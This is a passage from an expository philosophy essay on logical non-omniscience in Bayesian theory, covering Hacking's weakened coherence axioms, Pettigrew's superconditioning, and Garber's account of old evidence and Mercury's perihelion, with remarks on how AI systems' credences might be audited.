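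(In decimal notation, the two products above are 23 × 18 = 414 and 21 × 20 = 420, so the second is larger.)

The reasoning is ordinary decision theory, the kind used to decide whether to pay for a medical test. I. J. Good's theorem on the value of free information, also from 1967, uses the same kind of reasoning. The new element is that two of the three outcomes are logically impossible, yet the agent's credences in them sensibly guide what it does.

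The sum assumes that the calculation will be correct. If one calculation in ten goes wrong and a wrong answer wins nothing, the expected prize falls to $2.16, the gain to $1.36, and the limit to five steps. The sum also assumes that the agent knows roughly how many steps it needs, which is reasonable for multiplication but would not have been for proving Fermat's Last Theorem in 1900.

### Thinking about whether to think

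Working out the six-step limit also takes some arithmetic, which starts the regress in Savage's problem. If a theory required the best choice at every level, the agent could never start.

Hacking's theory avoids this paradox because its axioms constrain an agent only by what it knows. An agent that has not asked whether a calculation is worth doing does not know the answer, so it can guess at once or start multiplying without breaking any axiom. If it has an estimate of the effort involved, it can take that into account, and otherwise it can simply act. The agent could ask each question in the regress, but the axioms do not require it to ask any of them.

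This removes the paradox but does not give an agent a rule for when to stop. Suppose the agent expects six steps, spends $1.50 on them, and then discovers that it needs six more. If its credences have not changed, finishing still adds $1.60 to the expected prize and costs another $1.50, so it should carry on. It will then have paid $3.00 for a calculation worth $1.60. Each decision was reasonable, and nothing prevents a third round. A developer could cap the total number of steps, but the system would then sometimes give up just before the end.

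Later work has not settled the matter. Elga and Rayo apply expected utility maximisation to the choice of what to attend to next, much as in the competition. In *Logical Induction*, Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues (2016) discuss the wish, which they trace back to Savage, for a method that focuses on the questions relevant to a decision and uses no more resources on them than necessary. They say their own algorithm for assigning credences to mathematical sentences does not do this.

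### Safe from the equally ignorant

According to Hacking's revised Dutch book theorem, if an agent obeys the weakened axioms, a bettor who knows no more than the agent cannot be sure of winning money from it. The agent in the remote-digit example is therefore coherent, but an agent with credences of 0.75 in a proposition and 0.30 in its negation is still incoherent, because it knows that the two cannot both be true.

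Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in each of two sentences and does not know that they are incompatible. A bettor who does know sells the agent a $1 bet on each sentence for 60 cents. The bettor collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, so it gains at least 20 cents. The standard theory counts the agent as incoherent, but Hacking's does not.

In 1923 G. H. Hardy and J. E. Littlewood published two conjectures about prime numbers, one about the patterns in which primes occur and one about how many primes an interval can contain. In the early 1970s Douglas Hensley and Ian Richards proved that the two cannot both be true. A mathematician in 1950 who gave each a credence of 0.6 was open to a sure loss in the standard sense, but nobody at the time knew enough to arrange the bets. It would be strange to call that mathematician irrational, so Hacking's verdict seems clearly better here.

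The theorem is less reassuring as a guarantee for an AI system. An opponent with more computing power can choose the questions and work out the answers before offering any bets. It then knows more than the system, so the theorem no longer applies. Insiders can exploit empirical facts in the same way, and we don't consider an honest bookmaker irrational for losing to someone who has already seen the result of the race. But an opponent has to be lucky or well placed to see the result of a race early, whereas it can work out logical facts whenever it likes.

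An opponent with no more computing power than the system can still exploit it by knowing something the system can't feasibly work out. Suppose the opponent secretly picks two large primes, multiplies them, and shows the system only the product. It then offers bets on the last digit of the smaller prime. A large prime ends in 1, 3, 7 or 9, so the system might reasonably give each digit a credence of 1/4. The opponent can then buy a $1 bet on the correct digit for 25 cents and make a profit of 75 cents. Multiplying the primes takes a moment, but if they are large enough, no known method would let the system recover them on an ordinary computer in a reasonable time.

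A system that has to deal with such opponents needs defences from outside the theory. It could refuse bets, limit the stakes, or treat the offer of a bet as evidence about the answer. It could also pay less than its credence suggests, though no such discount helps against someone who knows the prime. If it pays 45 cents instead of 60 for each of the two incompatible bets, it spends 90 cents in total, and the bettor is no longer sure of a profit because one of the sentences may be true.

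Garrabrant and colleagues credit Hacking with calling for a weaker Dutch book criterion, and their own version limits bettors by computing time instead of by what the agent knows. Hacking's theorem is still useful against mistakes of the system's own making. If the system knows that two sentences are incompatible but bets as if they were not, any customer with the same information can profit, and the developer can prevent that.

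### Building it and checking it

For a finite list of sentences, a program can satisfy the weakened axioms exactly. Each piece of relevant knowledge gives an equation, such as "the credence in this sentence is 1" or "these two credences add up to that one". Finding numbers from 0 to 1 that satisfy these equations is a linear programming problem, and computers can solve very large ones quickly. If what the system knows is true, a solution always exists, because assigning 1 to the true sentences and 0 to the false ones satisfies every equation. The program can find a solution without knowing which sentences are true.

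Protecting an agent against every equally informed bettor may require more than this. The agent described earlier has credence 0.8 in each of three claims about A, B and C, of which at most two can be true. No two of the claims exclude each other, so if the agent has credences in nothing else, it breaks neither axiom, even if it knows that the three cannot all be true. A bettor who also knows this can still be sure of winning. The agent's credences break an axiom only when it also has credences in combinations of the claims, and the number of combinations doubles with each new claim.

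To check compliance, an outsider has to find out what the system knows. The examiner's sense of "knows" is convenient for this because the outsider can ask the system. If it answers that two sentences are incompatible and then reports a credence of 0.6 in each, the record of its answers proves that it has broken the rule.

A system could meet Hacking's standard by never acknowledging a logical relation, since it would then have none to respect. Dogramaci, who accuses a neighbouring theory of being vacuous but adopts the core of Hacking's, amends it for this reason. In his version, the axioms apply to whatever an agent is in a position to know about sentences it has considered or ought to have considered, so refusing to believe the conclusion of a simple inference is no excuse. But the examiner must then judge which inferences are simple and which questions the system ought to have considered,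 and two examiners could disagree about both. The chain of slips also becomes a bigger problem, because an agent may be in a position to know many steps it has never written down.

Pettigrew changes the definition to depend on what the agent's experience and reasoning have ruled out, rather than what it knows, because one may doubt that agents have all-or-nothing states such as knowledge. That doubt is reasonable about AI systems, whose answers can vary with the wording of a question. The drawback is that ruling something out happens inside the system, and an outsider may see no trace of it.

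### Credences before a proof

Garrabrant and colleagues complain that relaxing the axioms until someone has proved an implication does not settle what the credences should be before then. They call Hacking's methods "ultimately unsatisfactory", although they regard their own approach as similar in spirit. The weakened axioms do handle some unproved cases. For example, a system that knows a program cannot output both 0 and 1 on the same input cannot be certain of both outputs, even if it has no idea which is right. But the axioms also allow a baseless credence of 0.99 that the remote digit of π is 7, as long as the credences in all ten digits add up to 1, and no equally ignorant bettor can be sure of winning against an agent with those credences.

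The axioms also assign no weight to evidence that falls short of proof. When Yitang Zhang proved a bound on the gaps between primes, Garrabrant and colleagues were tempted to raise their credence in the twin prime conjecture, which states that infinitely many pairs of primes differ by 2. The bound was much larger than 2, so it neither proved nor disproved the conjecture. Under Hacking's theory, an agent could raise its credence, lower it, or leave it unchanged.

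In Hacking's defense, the ordinary axioms are just as permissive about empirical matters, since they allow an agent to be 99% confident of rain for no reason. He was also repairing a theory of personal probability, which by design leaves the starting point to the person. But in the empirical case, conditionalization also moves agents with different starting points toward agreement as evidence accumulates, under suitable conditions. Hacking pointed out that the axioms do not supply this rule without a further premise, which he called the dynamic assumption.

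When the agent with two credences of 0.6 learns that the sentences are incompatible, it has to lower at least one of them, but it may choose 0.5 and 0.5, or 0.6 and 0.4, or 0.1 and 0.1. Dogramaci thinks the theory needs more than rules for credences at a moment. It also needs rules for reasoning, and he proposes several. One applies when an agent finds that it is more confident of a sentence than of something it can know to follow from it. The agent must then raise the lower credence or reduce the higher one, and the rule allows either.

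## Pettigrew: learning logic by eliminating possibilities

Dogramaci's rules do not settle how much each credence should change when an agent discovers that two sentences are incompatible. Pettigrew narrows the choice by treating all learning as the elimination of possibilities. Seeing through the window that the street is wet eliminates the possibility that it is dry, and completing a truth table eliminates the possibility that the formula is false. He takes from Hacking the idea that a possibility stays open until the agent rules it out. He then works out what an agent's credences must be like while certain possibilities are open, and how those credences must change when the agent rules some of the possibilities out.

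### Credences as averages

A possibility makes each sentence on an agent's list true or false, so one can write it as a row of 1s and 0s. Pettigrew requires the agent's credences to be a weighted average of the rows the agent has not ruled out, a requirement he calls Personal Probabilism. The weights must be non-negative, add up to 1, and be the same for every sentence. The agent's credence in a sentence is then the total weight of the remaining rows in which that sentence is true.

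This is stricter than Hacking's two axioms, which could allow an agent to have credence 0.8 in each of three claims when at most two can be true. Once the agent knows that the three cannot all be true, no open row contains more than two 1s, so the credences in any average of those rows add up to at most 2. Three credences of 0.8 add up to 2.4, which exceeds that limit.

The betting argument supports only this requirement. If an agent's credences are an average of the open rows, the price it pays for any set of bets is the same average of what the bets would return in those rows. An average cannot be higher than everything it averages, so the agent does not lose in at least one open possibility. De Finetti proved the converse, that an agent whose credences are not such an average can be made to lose in every open possibility. With three sentences, the credences can be pictured as a point in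 a cube whose corners are the rows, and the averages of the open rows fill the solid between the open corners. If the agent's point lies outside that solid, a plane separates the two, and the tilt of the plane gives a bettor the stakes that guarantee the loss. This reasoning does not require the rows to be logically possible.

In 1998, the philosopher James Joyce developed an argument for the probability axioms based on accuracy instead of money. On this view, credences are defective if some other credences would be closer to the truth whatever the truth turned out to be. Suppose the student with the truth table for Peirce's Law has a credence of 0.6 in the law. If the formula is true, the squared error is 0.16, and certainty would reduce it to 0. If only the possibility where the formula is true counts, certainty is therefore better in every case. But if the student has not yet ruled out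 that the formula is false, certainty risks an error of 1 instead of 0.36, so it is not better in every case. As with bets, the general result is that an alternative can be more accurate in every open possibility only if the agent's credences are not an average of the open rows. This holds for squared error and for many other measures on which an agent with any given credence expects that credence to be the most accurate.

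Dogramaci rejects the usual accuracy argument because a rational attitude is not the same as an accurate one. Believing Fermat's Last Theorem without knowing of any proof would be accurate but not rational. The objection has less force against Pettigrew's version, in which the alternative has to be more accurate in every possibility that the agent itself has left open.

### Three sentences

Pettigrew illustrates the requirement with an agent that has credences in A, B, and a third sentence, "A or B". At first the agent has not noticed how the third sentence relates to the other two.

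| A | B | "A or B" | Open at first | Open once the agent sees what "A or B" means | Open once it learns that A and B are not both true |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | no |
| 1 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | yes | no | no |
| 0 | 0 | 0 | yes | yes | yes |

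With all eight rows open, every set of credences is allowed, including 0.9 in A and 0.1 in "A or B". With four open, the credence in "A or B" must be at least as high as each of the credences in A and B, and no higher than their sum. With three open, it must equal their sum. So the ordinary addition rule applies to the agent only after it has done the relevant logic.

When the agent sees what "A or B" means, it does not learn any sentence on its list, because none of the three is true in exactly the four rows that remain. It therefore has no sentence to conditionalize on. Adding a fourth sentence that states how the third relates to A and B would increase the number of rows to sixteen, and the agent would have to learn what the fourth sentence means before using it. Pettigrew concludes that some logical learning has to remove rows directly.

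Other logical learning follows the usual pattern of conditionalization. The student with credence 0.6 in Peirce's Law can conditionalize on it after completing the truth table. This can change the student's other credences, because the student had given some weight to rows where the formula is false.

### Superconditioning

Superconditioning is a rule that covers both kinds of learning. It starts from a set of weights that yields the agent's present credences. When the agent learns something, the rule sets the weights of the eliminated rows to zero and scales up the rest in proportion so that they add up to 1. The new credence in a sentence is the total new weight of the rows in which it is true. Strictly, the rule applies to a plan, which gives the agent a new set of credences for each thing it might learn. A plan is superconditioning if a single set of weights produces both the present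 credences and all the planned ones.

In Pettigrew's example, an agent that already understands "A or B" is drawing up a truth table that will show whether A and B are both true. Its credences are 1/4 in A, 2/3 in B and 3/4 in "A or B". The weights behind them are:

- 2/12 for both being true;
- 1/12 for A alone;
- 6/12 for B alone;
- 3/12 for neither.

If the table shows that A and B are not both true, the 2/12 disappears and the other weights become 1/10, 6/10 and 3/10. The new credences are 1/10 in A, 6/10 in B and 7/10 in "A or B". If the table shows that both are true, all three credences rise to 1.

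Only one set of weights fits those starting credences, so the rule gives a single answer. Often, though, several sets fit and the answer depends on which one is used. If the earlier agent with credence 0.6 in each of two sentences, F and G, has no other credences, the weight on both being true could be anything from 0.2 to 0.6. Learning that they are not both true would lower each credence to 0.5 if that weight was 0.2, to 1/3 if it was 0.4, and to 0 if it was 0.6. Superconditioning therefore permits any equal pair of credences from 0 to 0.5, but it rules out a move to 0.6 and 0.4, which Hacking's axioms allow.

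A bettor can exploit an agent that plans to move to credences of 0.6 in F and 0.4 in G if it learns that F and G are not both true. Before the agent finds out, the bettor buys two bets on F from it for $6 each and sells it one bet on G for $6, which leaves the agent $6 up. Each bet pays $10 if its sentence is true. If both sentences turn out to be true, the agent pays out $20, collects $10, and ends up $4 down. Otherwise, the agent buys back the bets on F for $12 in total, sells its bet on G for $4, and ends up $2 down.

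Pettigrew proves that an agent is open to this kind of Dutch book over time exactly when its plan is not superconditioning. He proves a parallel result for accuracy, where the total error is the error of the present credences plus that of the planned ones. Some older arguments for conditionalization are based on which plan the agent should expect to do best. They do not carry over directly, because this agent has credences in a few sentences and none in the individual rows.

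### Learning something false

A system that calculates can miscalculate and become certain of something false. Staffel and De Bona (2023), in *An Improved Argument for Superconditionalization*, point out that Pettigrew's proof leaves out the real outcome in such cases, because it counts losses only in possibilities that fit what the agent has just learned. In their example, an agent has credence 0.8 in E and 0.4 in "E and X". On learning E, it should move to credence 0.5 in X, but it plans to move to 0.4. The usual Dutch book costs it 8 cents if E is true. If E and X are both false but the agent becomes certain of E, the same bets leave it 32 cents ahead.

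Their repair starts from a different principle, that an agent's present credences must be a weighted average of the credences it might come to have. In the truth-table example, the weights are 1/6 for the credences after learning that A and B are both true, and 5/6 for the credences after learning that they are not both true. The present credence in A is therefore 1/6 × 1 + 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/4. An agent that violates the principle can lose money in every possibility, whatever it becomes certain of. If each planned set of credences also fits what the agent would then be certain of, superconditioning follows.

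So the rule applies to mistakes too. Staffel and De Bona imagine Bob, who calculates whether a tree is strong enough to hold a swing for his children, makes an avoidable error, and concludes that it is. By their argument, he should update on this result as he would on a correct one. One response is to accept this as the right verdict from Bob's point of view. Another is to add separate norms for what an agent may become certain of. A third is to stop using Bayesian models for logical learning. A developer who wants to use the theory would surely need the separate norms, since updating correctly on a wrong calculation doesn't make the swing safe. Even the standard theory needs some norms of this kind, because conditionalization does not forbid an agent from becoming certain of a lucky guess.

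### Doing too little logic

An agent that never reasons about its sentences keeps every row open and cannot violate Personal Probabilism. Pettigrew uses Good's theorem to explain what is wrong with such an agent. By the agent's own credences, getting free information before deciding is at least as good as deciding at once, and better if the information might change the decision.

Calculation is not free, so Pettigrew adds a cost, *r*. Let *c*(*w*) be the agent's credence in possibility *w*, and *u* the value of an outcome. Let *a* be the option it would choose now, and *a*<sub>w</sub> the option it would choose after calculating if *w* were the case. The agent ought to calculate if

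*r* < Σ<sub>w</sub> *c*(*w*) × [*u*(*a*<sub>w</sub>, *w*) − *u*(*a*, *w*)].

In Hacking's competition with binary products, the right-hand side was $1.60. A competent reasoner can see with almost no effort that if neither A nor B is true then A is not true, so they have no excuse for doubting it. The standard also varies with the person. A lecturer who has derived a law a hundred times has less excuse for doubting it than a first-year student who finds the derivation hard.

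When several sets of weights fit an agent's credences, Pettigrew holds that the agent must calculate only if calculating is the better choice on all of them. Suppose that the agent with credence 0.6 in F and 0.6 in G can win $10 by correctly answering whether both are true. If its weight on both being true is 0.2, a guess of "no" is worth $8, so calculating adds $2. If the weight is 0.5, either guess is worth $5, so calculating adds $5. The agent must therefore calculate if calculating costs less than $2, and should guess if it costs more than $5. If the cost is between $2 and $5, the theory requires neither.

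Schwarz, in *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, argues that Good's conclusion is false in general and looks for the fault in the proof's presuppositions. One presupposition is that acquiring the information does not affect how well the options turn out. This would fail if a bettor worsened the odds after seeing the agent start to calculate. A developer would have to check for effects like this before using the formula.

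Under a version of the theorem for accuracy, an agent should expect information to make its credences more accurate whenever the information might change them, even if no decision depends on it. Someone still has to decide how to weigh accuracy against the resources used to get it. But if calculation uses no resources, that weighting no longer matters, and the agent ought to settle every question it has doubts about that calculation can settle, which brings back omniscience for those questions. Pettigrew counts this in the theory's favour, because it explains why such an agent should know logic but need not know every empirical fact, since observation would still use resources.

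For a real system, the requirement becomes stricter as computing gets cheaper. A system may guess without fault when the calculation about F and G costs $3, but if the price falls to $1, the same guess from the same credences is a failure.

### Can anyone break the rules?

Dogramaci doubts that theories of this kind forbid anything. He first made this objection to the philosopher Robbie Williams, who leaves a person's possibilities undefined but ties them to what "might" be true for that person. Suppose someone gives credence 0.5 to rain tomorrow, 0.5 to snow, and 0.75 to rain or snow. This looks like a mistake if rain and snow exclude each other, but one can always add that, for this person, it might both rain and snow. Dogramaci thinks it is never correct to call people irrational when attributing one more open possibility to them would explain their credences without any drawback.

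Pettigrew replies that although there may be no sentence that everyone must be certain of, some people may still have to be certain of some sentences. He has often taught and proved that "if p then q" implies "if not q then not p", and has ruled out every possibility in which this fails, so his credence in it must be 1. If whatever sets his credences malfunctioned and gave it 0.5, he would violate this requirement. This answers the charge only if what he has ruled out is a fact separate from his credences.

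Changes in credence over time are harder to excuse. Staffel and De Bona suppose that the person in the weather example learns that it is snowing, and moves to credence 1 in snow but 0.25 in "rain or snow". To excuse this, we would have to claim retroactively that the person had earlier allowed for possibilities in which it snows but "rain or snow" is false. Staffel and De Bona find it implausible that the person thought this, even where the excuse is technically available. They seem to be right, which suggests that a tester should examine sequences of credences, since almost any single set can be excused.

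Williams considered treating as possible for a person only what the logic they accept allows. Dogramaci reports that Williams recognised a consequence of this, which is that anyone who accepts classical logic and is confident of the axioms of arithmetic would have to be confident of Fermat's Last Theorem. Pettigrew's theory is meant to avoid this, since an agent rules out a possibility only by doing the reasoning that eliminates it.

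The "revenge" objection is that the original problem returns on a smaller scale. A sentence might be true in every open row without the agent noticing, and Personal Probabilism would still require the agent to be certain of it. Pettigrew replies that an agent cannot rule out every possibility in which a sentence is false without realising it. The example of the student with a hundred steps of a proof on separate slips makes this doubtful. If the student rules out every row where line 1 is true and line 2 false, or line 2 is true and line 3 false, no row remains where line 1 is true and line 3 false, even though the student may never have compared lines 1 and 3. One could insist that a row closes only when the student has considered that row, but a hundred lines have more than 10<sup>30</sup> rows, too many for the student to consider individually.

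The number of rows is a problem for a program too. If the program can list the open rows, finding suitable weights is a linear programming problem, as it was under Hacking's axioms. If the list would be too long, the program has to store the rules that exclude rows instead. Checking its credences is then as hard as checking coherence, which is NP-complete.

### What has a machine ruled out?

Pettigrew's theory is a more detailed specification than Hacking's of how to update, but it constrains credences before a calculation no better. An agent may still give credence 0.99 to the 10<sup>100</sup>th digit of π being 7. Good's theorem can imply that the agent should calculate a digit when doing so takes little computation, but calculating this one takes a great deal.

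A further difficulty is that an outsider who sees only credences may not know the weights behind them. Huttegger's *Superconditioning* (2024) examines when a change in credences could have come from conditionalizing on something outside the agent's own propositions. When the number of possibilities is finite, a single change could have come about this way as long as no possibility goes from zero credence to a positive one. The condition is much stronger if the observer knows all the credences the agent might have moved to. The earlier credences must then be a weighted average of the possible later ones, the same principle that Staffel and De Bona use.

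Huttegger applies this to a machine imagined by the philosopher Brian Skyrms. Its engineer can see how its credences change but cannot see the machine-language level, where it may be conditionalizing. If the visible credences fail the averaging test, the machine cannot be conditionalizing at that level. An auditor could test a real program by restarting it from a saved state, giving it a different result each time, and comparing the credences it adopts. For a logical question, all but one of those results would be false. Passing the test would not show that the program had learned anything legitimate, since, as Huttegger notes, the hidden propositions on which it conditionalizes might be mere mathematical artefacts.

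The auditor also needs to know when a machine has ruled something out. Pettigrew sets aside the question of how agents acquire new information, which the philosopher Jonathan Weisberg calls the input problem, but he sketches one possible answer. A process of reasoning or observation ends in a set of possibilities, and it is reliable if that set tends to contain the actual one. An agent rules out a possibility when a reliable process leaves it outside the set.

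A developer would have to decide which of the system's processes count as ruling out possibilities. Suppose a system writes out a correct proof and then reports credence 0.7 in the conclusion. It has violated Personal Probabilism if writing the proof rules out the possibilities in which the conclusion is false, but not if only a separate proof-checking program can rule them out and nobody has run it. Counting only what the checker accepts would give an auditor a clear record of what the system has ruled out, but would omit everything the system had worked out informally. Counting every written argument would include that work, but would also require the system to be certain of the conclusions of its bad arguments.

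## Garber: entailments as unanalysed sentences

To apply Pettigrew's rule to a system, one must first decide what the system has ruled out. An older proposal makes that decision easier by representing each logical relation as a sentence with its own credence. An agent can then learn that one claim entails another by conditionalizing on that sentence, just as it learns from observation. Garber developed the idea in *Old Evidence and Logical Omniscience in Bayesian Confirmation Theory* (1983) to solve a puzzle about how scientists use facts they already know.

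### Mercury's orbit

Mercury's perihelion, the point in its orbit closest to the sun, advances a little with each orbit. Nineteenth-century astronomers found that it advances slightly faster than Newton's theory allows. *Putting on the Garber Style?* (Howson 2017) gives the unexplained part as 45 seconds of arc per century, give or take 5. In 1915 Einstein calculated from general relativity that it should be 43. He had not used the observed figure to construct the theory, and physicists have treated Mercury's orbit as strong support for it ever since.

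In 1980 the philosopher Clark Glymour pointed out that Bayesian theory has trouble explaining how evidence that is already known can confirm a hypothesis. Bayesians ordinarily say that evidence E confirms a hypothesis H if the credence in H given E is higher than the credence in H alone. By 1915 astronomers had been certain of the anomaly in Mercury's orbit for decades, so their credence in it was already 1, and conditionalizing on it would not have changed their credence in general relativity. By the Bayesian definition, then, the anomaly could not have confirmed the theory.

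Saying that nobody is completely certain of anything barely helps. If the credence in E is 0.999, becoming certain of E can multiply the credence in H by at most 1/0.999, an increase of about 0.1%. Jeffrey proves the general result in *Bayesianism with a Human Face* (1983).

Garber separates the question of why Einstein's confidence in general relativity rose in 1915 from the question of why we still call Mercury's orbit good evidence for the theory, now that both are familiar and neither changes anyone's mind. He is mainly concerned with the first. For the second, he suggests asking what we would think of the theory if we had not known about the orbit. Eells (1990), in *Bayesian Problems of Old Evidence*, doubts that this kind of question always has an answer. Without the evidence, people might never have thought of the theory, and in some cases the person might not be alive to have an opinion,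 because knowing the evidence once saved their life.

Garber answers that Einstein learned something new that year when he found that general relativity entails the figure. If Einstein had built the theory to produce the figure, his initial credence in the theory would already have reflected the entailment, and he would have had nothing left to learn. A logically omniscient agent is always in that position, because it sees at once everything a new theory entails. Garber concludes that Bayesians cannot fully explain learning from observation until they can explain learning logic. He adds that being ignorant of the smallest prime above one million should be no more irrational than being ignorant of how many volumes the Library of Congress holds.

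### Two models of learning an entailment

Garber compares two models of what an agent should do when it learns that H entails E. In the evolving probability model, which he traces to I. J. Good, the agent raises its credence in E given H to 1 and then adjusts its other credences to make them coherent again, or as close to coherent as it can. In the conditionalization model, the agent's new credence in any sentence is its old credence in that sentence given "H entails E".

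He has three arguments against evolving probability:

- It does not settle what happens to H. Suppose the agent has credence 0.4 in H and 0.3 in "H and E". It can comply by lowering H to 0.3, by raising "H and E" to 0.4, or by raising both to 0.5.
- It treats logic and observation differently, since the agent conditionalizes on what it observes but follows another rule for what it proves. Using the evolving rule for both would only make learning from observation equally vague.
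- It fails for old evidence. If the agent is already certain of E, its credence in E given H is already 1, so the rule tells it to change nothing.

The argument from old evidence is decisive, because the model cannot represent the case that prompted the discussion. The vagueness is also a serious fault in a specification, and Hacking's axioms share it. The complaint about unequal treatment is less serious, because a developer could accept separate rules for proofs and observations if both worked.

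The conditionalization model has the usual problem that if H does entail E, the ordinary axioms already require credence 1 in "H entails E", so conditionalizing on it has no effect.

### A language for the problem at hand

Garber's solution depends on what Bayesian theory is for. Global Bayesians, such as Rudolf Carnap, want to design what Garber calls a "scientific robot", which would take in all the evidence and produce a credence for every hypothesis in one ideal language of science. The possibilities are then all the consistent descriptions of the world in that language, so logical omniscience follows. Garber doubts such a language could exist and points out that scientists who use Bayesian methods work with much less. He prefers local Bayesianism, which he compares to a hand-held calculator. The user enters only the sentences that matter to the problem and their initial credences.

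Inside the calculator, each of these sentences is atomic, which means it has no parts. H might stand for a theory that takes a textbook to explain, but the calculator contains only the letter. Garber enters "H entails E" as another atomic sentence. The user knows what it means, but nothing in the calculator represents that meaning.

The possibilities are now all the ways of making the atomic sentences true or false. For H, E and "H entails E" there are eight, just as Pettigrew's agent starts with eight rows for A, B and "A or B". Coherence relative to these rows requires certainty only about tautologies built from the atomic sentences, such as "either H entails E or it does not". An agent's credence in "H entails E" can be anything from 0 to 1.

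To give the new sentences some of the meaning of "entails", Garber adds a constraint called (K\*):

P(A and B and "A entails B") = P(A and "A entails B").

The agent must give no credence to the case where A is true, A entails B, and B is false, which rules out one of the eight rows. This is a probabilistic form of modus ponens, the rule for inferring "B" from "A" and "if A then B".

Several sensible principles follow. An agent that is certain that A entails B must be at least as confident of B as of A. If it learns that A entails B and that B is false, or that A entails two contradictory claims, its credence in A must fall to 0.

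Garber proves that (K\*) does not bring omniscience back. Even in a language with infinitely many atomic sentences, some coherent credences satisfy (K\*) and give every entailment a value strictly between 0 and 1, except the claim that a tautology entails a contradiction, which must get 0. He also proves a result about old evidence. Suitable credences exist for any starting values strictly between 0 and 1 for H and for "H entails E", under mild conditions on H and E. There are infinitely many ways to fill in the other credences so that E is certain and learning the entailment raises the credence in H.

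The agent may therefore be certain of a tautology of the form "if A then B" while doubting that A entails B. Garber replies that a sentence can be true without being a logical truth, so one can be sure it is true but unsure whether logic guarantees it. For readers who still find this odd, he offers an optional rule that makes the agent certain of the entailment whenever "if A then B" is a tautology of the original language. But he warns against extending the rule to every case where the agent is certain of "if A then B". Someone who is certain of E, such as a description of Mercury's orbit, is also certain of "if H then E" for any theory H, so the extended rule would make them certain that every theory entails E.

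### From 0.4 to 0.75

In Garber's numerical example, the agent is certain of E and has credence 0.4 in both H and "H entails E". Because E is certain, only four rows have any weight:

| H | "H entails E" | Credence before | Credence after learning that H entails E |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| true | false | 0.1 | 0 |
| false | true | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| false | false | 0.5 | 0 |

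When the agent learns that H entails E, it drops the two rows where that entailment is false and divides the credences in the remaining rows by their sum, 0.4. Its credence in H rises from 0.4 to 0.3 ÷ 0.4, or 0.75, although it has learned nothing new about E.

The increase comes from the initial weights. This agent thinks that H has a 75% chance of entailing E if H is true (0.3 ÷ 0.4) and only a 17% chance if H is false (0.1 ÷ 0.6). Garber notes that learning the entailment raises the agent's credence in H exactly when the entailment is more likely if H is true than if H is false. If the four weights were 0.1, 0.3, 0.3 and 0.3, the agent would still start with a credence of 0.4 in both H and the entailment, but the same discovery would lower its credence in H to 0.25. With both starting credences fixed at 0.4, the weight on the top row can be anything from 0 to 0.4, so the new credence in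 H can be anything from 0 to 1. Garber proves that old evidence *can* support a new theory in a Bayesian model.

### Is the new sentence about entailment?

Garber admits in a note that (K\*) also holds if one reads "A entails B" as "A and B". In *The problem of old evidence*, van Fraassen (1988) treats this as a serious failing. He imagines a dogmatic Bayesian who insists that any scientist whose confidence rises must have conditionalized on something, and who gives it a name. Garber's theorems would be just as true of that unknown something. Van Fraassen argues that one must require more than modus ponens to show that the scientist learned an *entailment*.

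Van Fraassen tries adding conditional proof, the rule that if one can derive B after assuming A, then A implies B. His version compares the agent's present credences with a set of alternatives. If every alternative treats B as certain given A, the agent must be certain that A entails B. Suppose the alternatives are the credences the agent could reach by further learning. Conditionalization never raises a credence of 0, so an agent that is certain of E now will be certain of E in all of them. The agent must therefore already be certain that H entails E, and the problem of old evidence returns. Van Fraassen proves that "A entails B" then always has the same credence as "it is not the case that A is true and B false". The alternatives could instead include credences the agent would have had without the evidence, but then those credences have to be specified.

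He is right that (K\*) does not make the sentence mean "entails". But his version of conditional proof seems too strong, because it lets an agent infer an entailment just from being certain of E. Knowing Mercury's orbit, for example, is not enough to derive it from a theory. A developer can also give the sentence its meaning from outside the system's credences. If the system may conditionalize on "H entails E" only after a proof checker has accepted a derivation of E from H, then the sentence is about entailment in the way that matters, even though (K\*) does not guarantee this.

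Eells objects to where Garber draws the line between what an agent must know and what it may doubt. The agent must be certain of every tautology in the calculator's language, however long, but it may doubt "everything that is F is F" if the user has entered this as an atomic sentence. It might even be certain of a complicated tautology while doubting an entailment of the same form, because the form of the entailment is hidden inside an atomic sentence. Howson calls this "selective blindness". Eells thinks Hacking's theory requires too little, since it demands only that agents not know themselves to be incoherent. Eells says the line should depend on how complex a logical fact is, but he does not supply a measure of complexity.

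This objection succeeds against Garber's account of rational people, but it is less damaging to a tool. If a user enters three sentences, the truth table has eight rows, and a program can recognise every tautology about those sentences. The objection is strong again in Garber's infinite language, where the tautologies are as hard to recognise as those of ordinary logic.

### When should confidence rise?

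Garber said he could not give an illuminating account of when an entailment ought to raise confidence in H. Jeffrey gives an example where it should not. If a theory of acupuncture turned out to imply the correct value of the gravitational red shift, an effect predicted by general relativity, that would count against the theory, because it would probably be inconsistent and so imply everything.

With help from three colleagues, Jeffrey found a condition under which learning that H entails E raises an agent's confidence in H. His example is Newton, who expected his theory of gravitation to imply something about the tides before he knew what. Simplified, the condition is that the agent's confidence in H would not fall if they learned that H entails either E or its negation, without learning which. Since E is known to be true, H must be false if it entails the negation. Learning that H entails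 E rules out that possibility, so confidence in H rises.

Eells shows that this condition excludes many ordinary cases. Suppose an agent has credence 0.6 in H, and credence 0.3 in each of "H entails E" and "H entails not-E". H can be true only in the half of these cases where it entails E, so the agent's credence in H given that it entails one or the other is at most 0.5, and the condition fails because this is below 0.6. Yet learning that H entails E could raise the agent's credence in H to 0.9. Sprenger (2015), in *A Novel Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, adds that if a theory makes a definite claim about the tides, this is a reason to investigate it but hardly a reason to believe it, since a theory that makes more claims can be wrong in more ways.

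In 1992, John Earman proposed an alternative that assumes H is more credible if it entails E than if it entails neither E nor its negation. In the example, H might have credence 0.9 if it entails E, 0.825 if it entails neither, and 0 if it entails not-E. The overall credence of 0.6 is a weighted average of these, so it must be lower than the highest. The derivation is sound, but as Sprenger says, the assumption is very close to the conclusion.

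Hartmann and Fitelson (2015), in *A New Garber-Style Solution to the Problem of Old Evidence*, try to make the approach more general by replacing "entails" with "adequately explains". They consider whether H explains E and whether its closest competitor does, which gives four cases. They assume that H is more credible if it alone explains E than if only the competitor does or neither does. They also assume that H is more credible if both explain E than if only the competitor does, and no less credible than if neither does. H is therefore at least as credible in each case where it explains E as in each case where it doesn't, so learning that H explains E should raise confidence in H. The argument does not require E to be certain.

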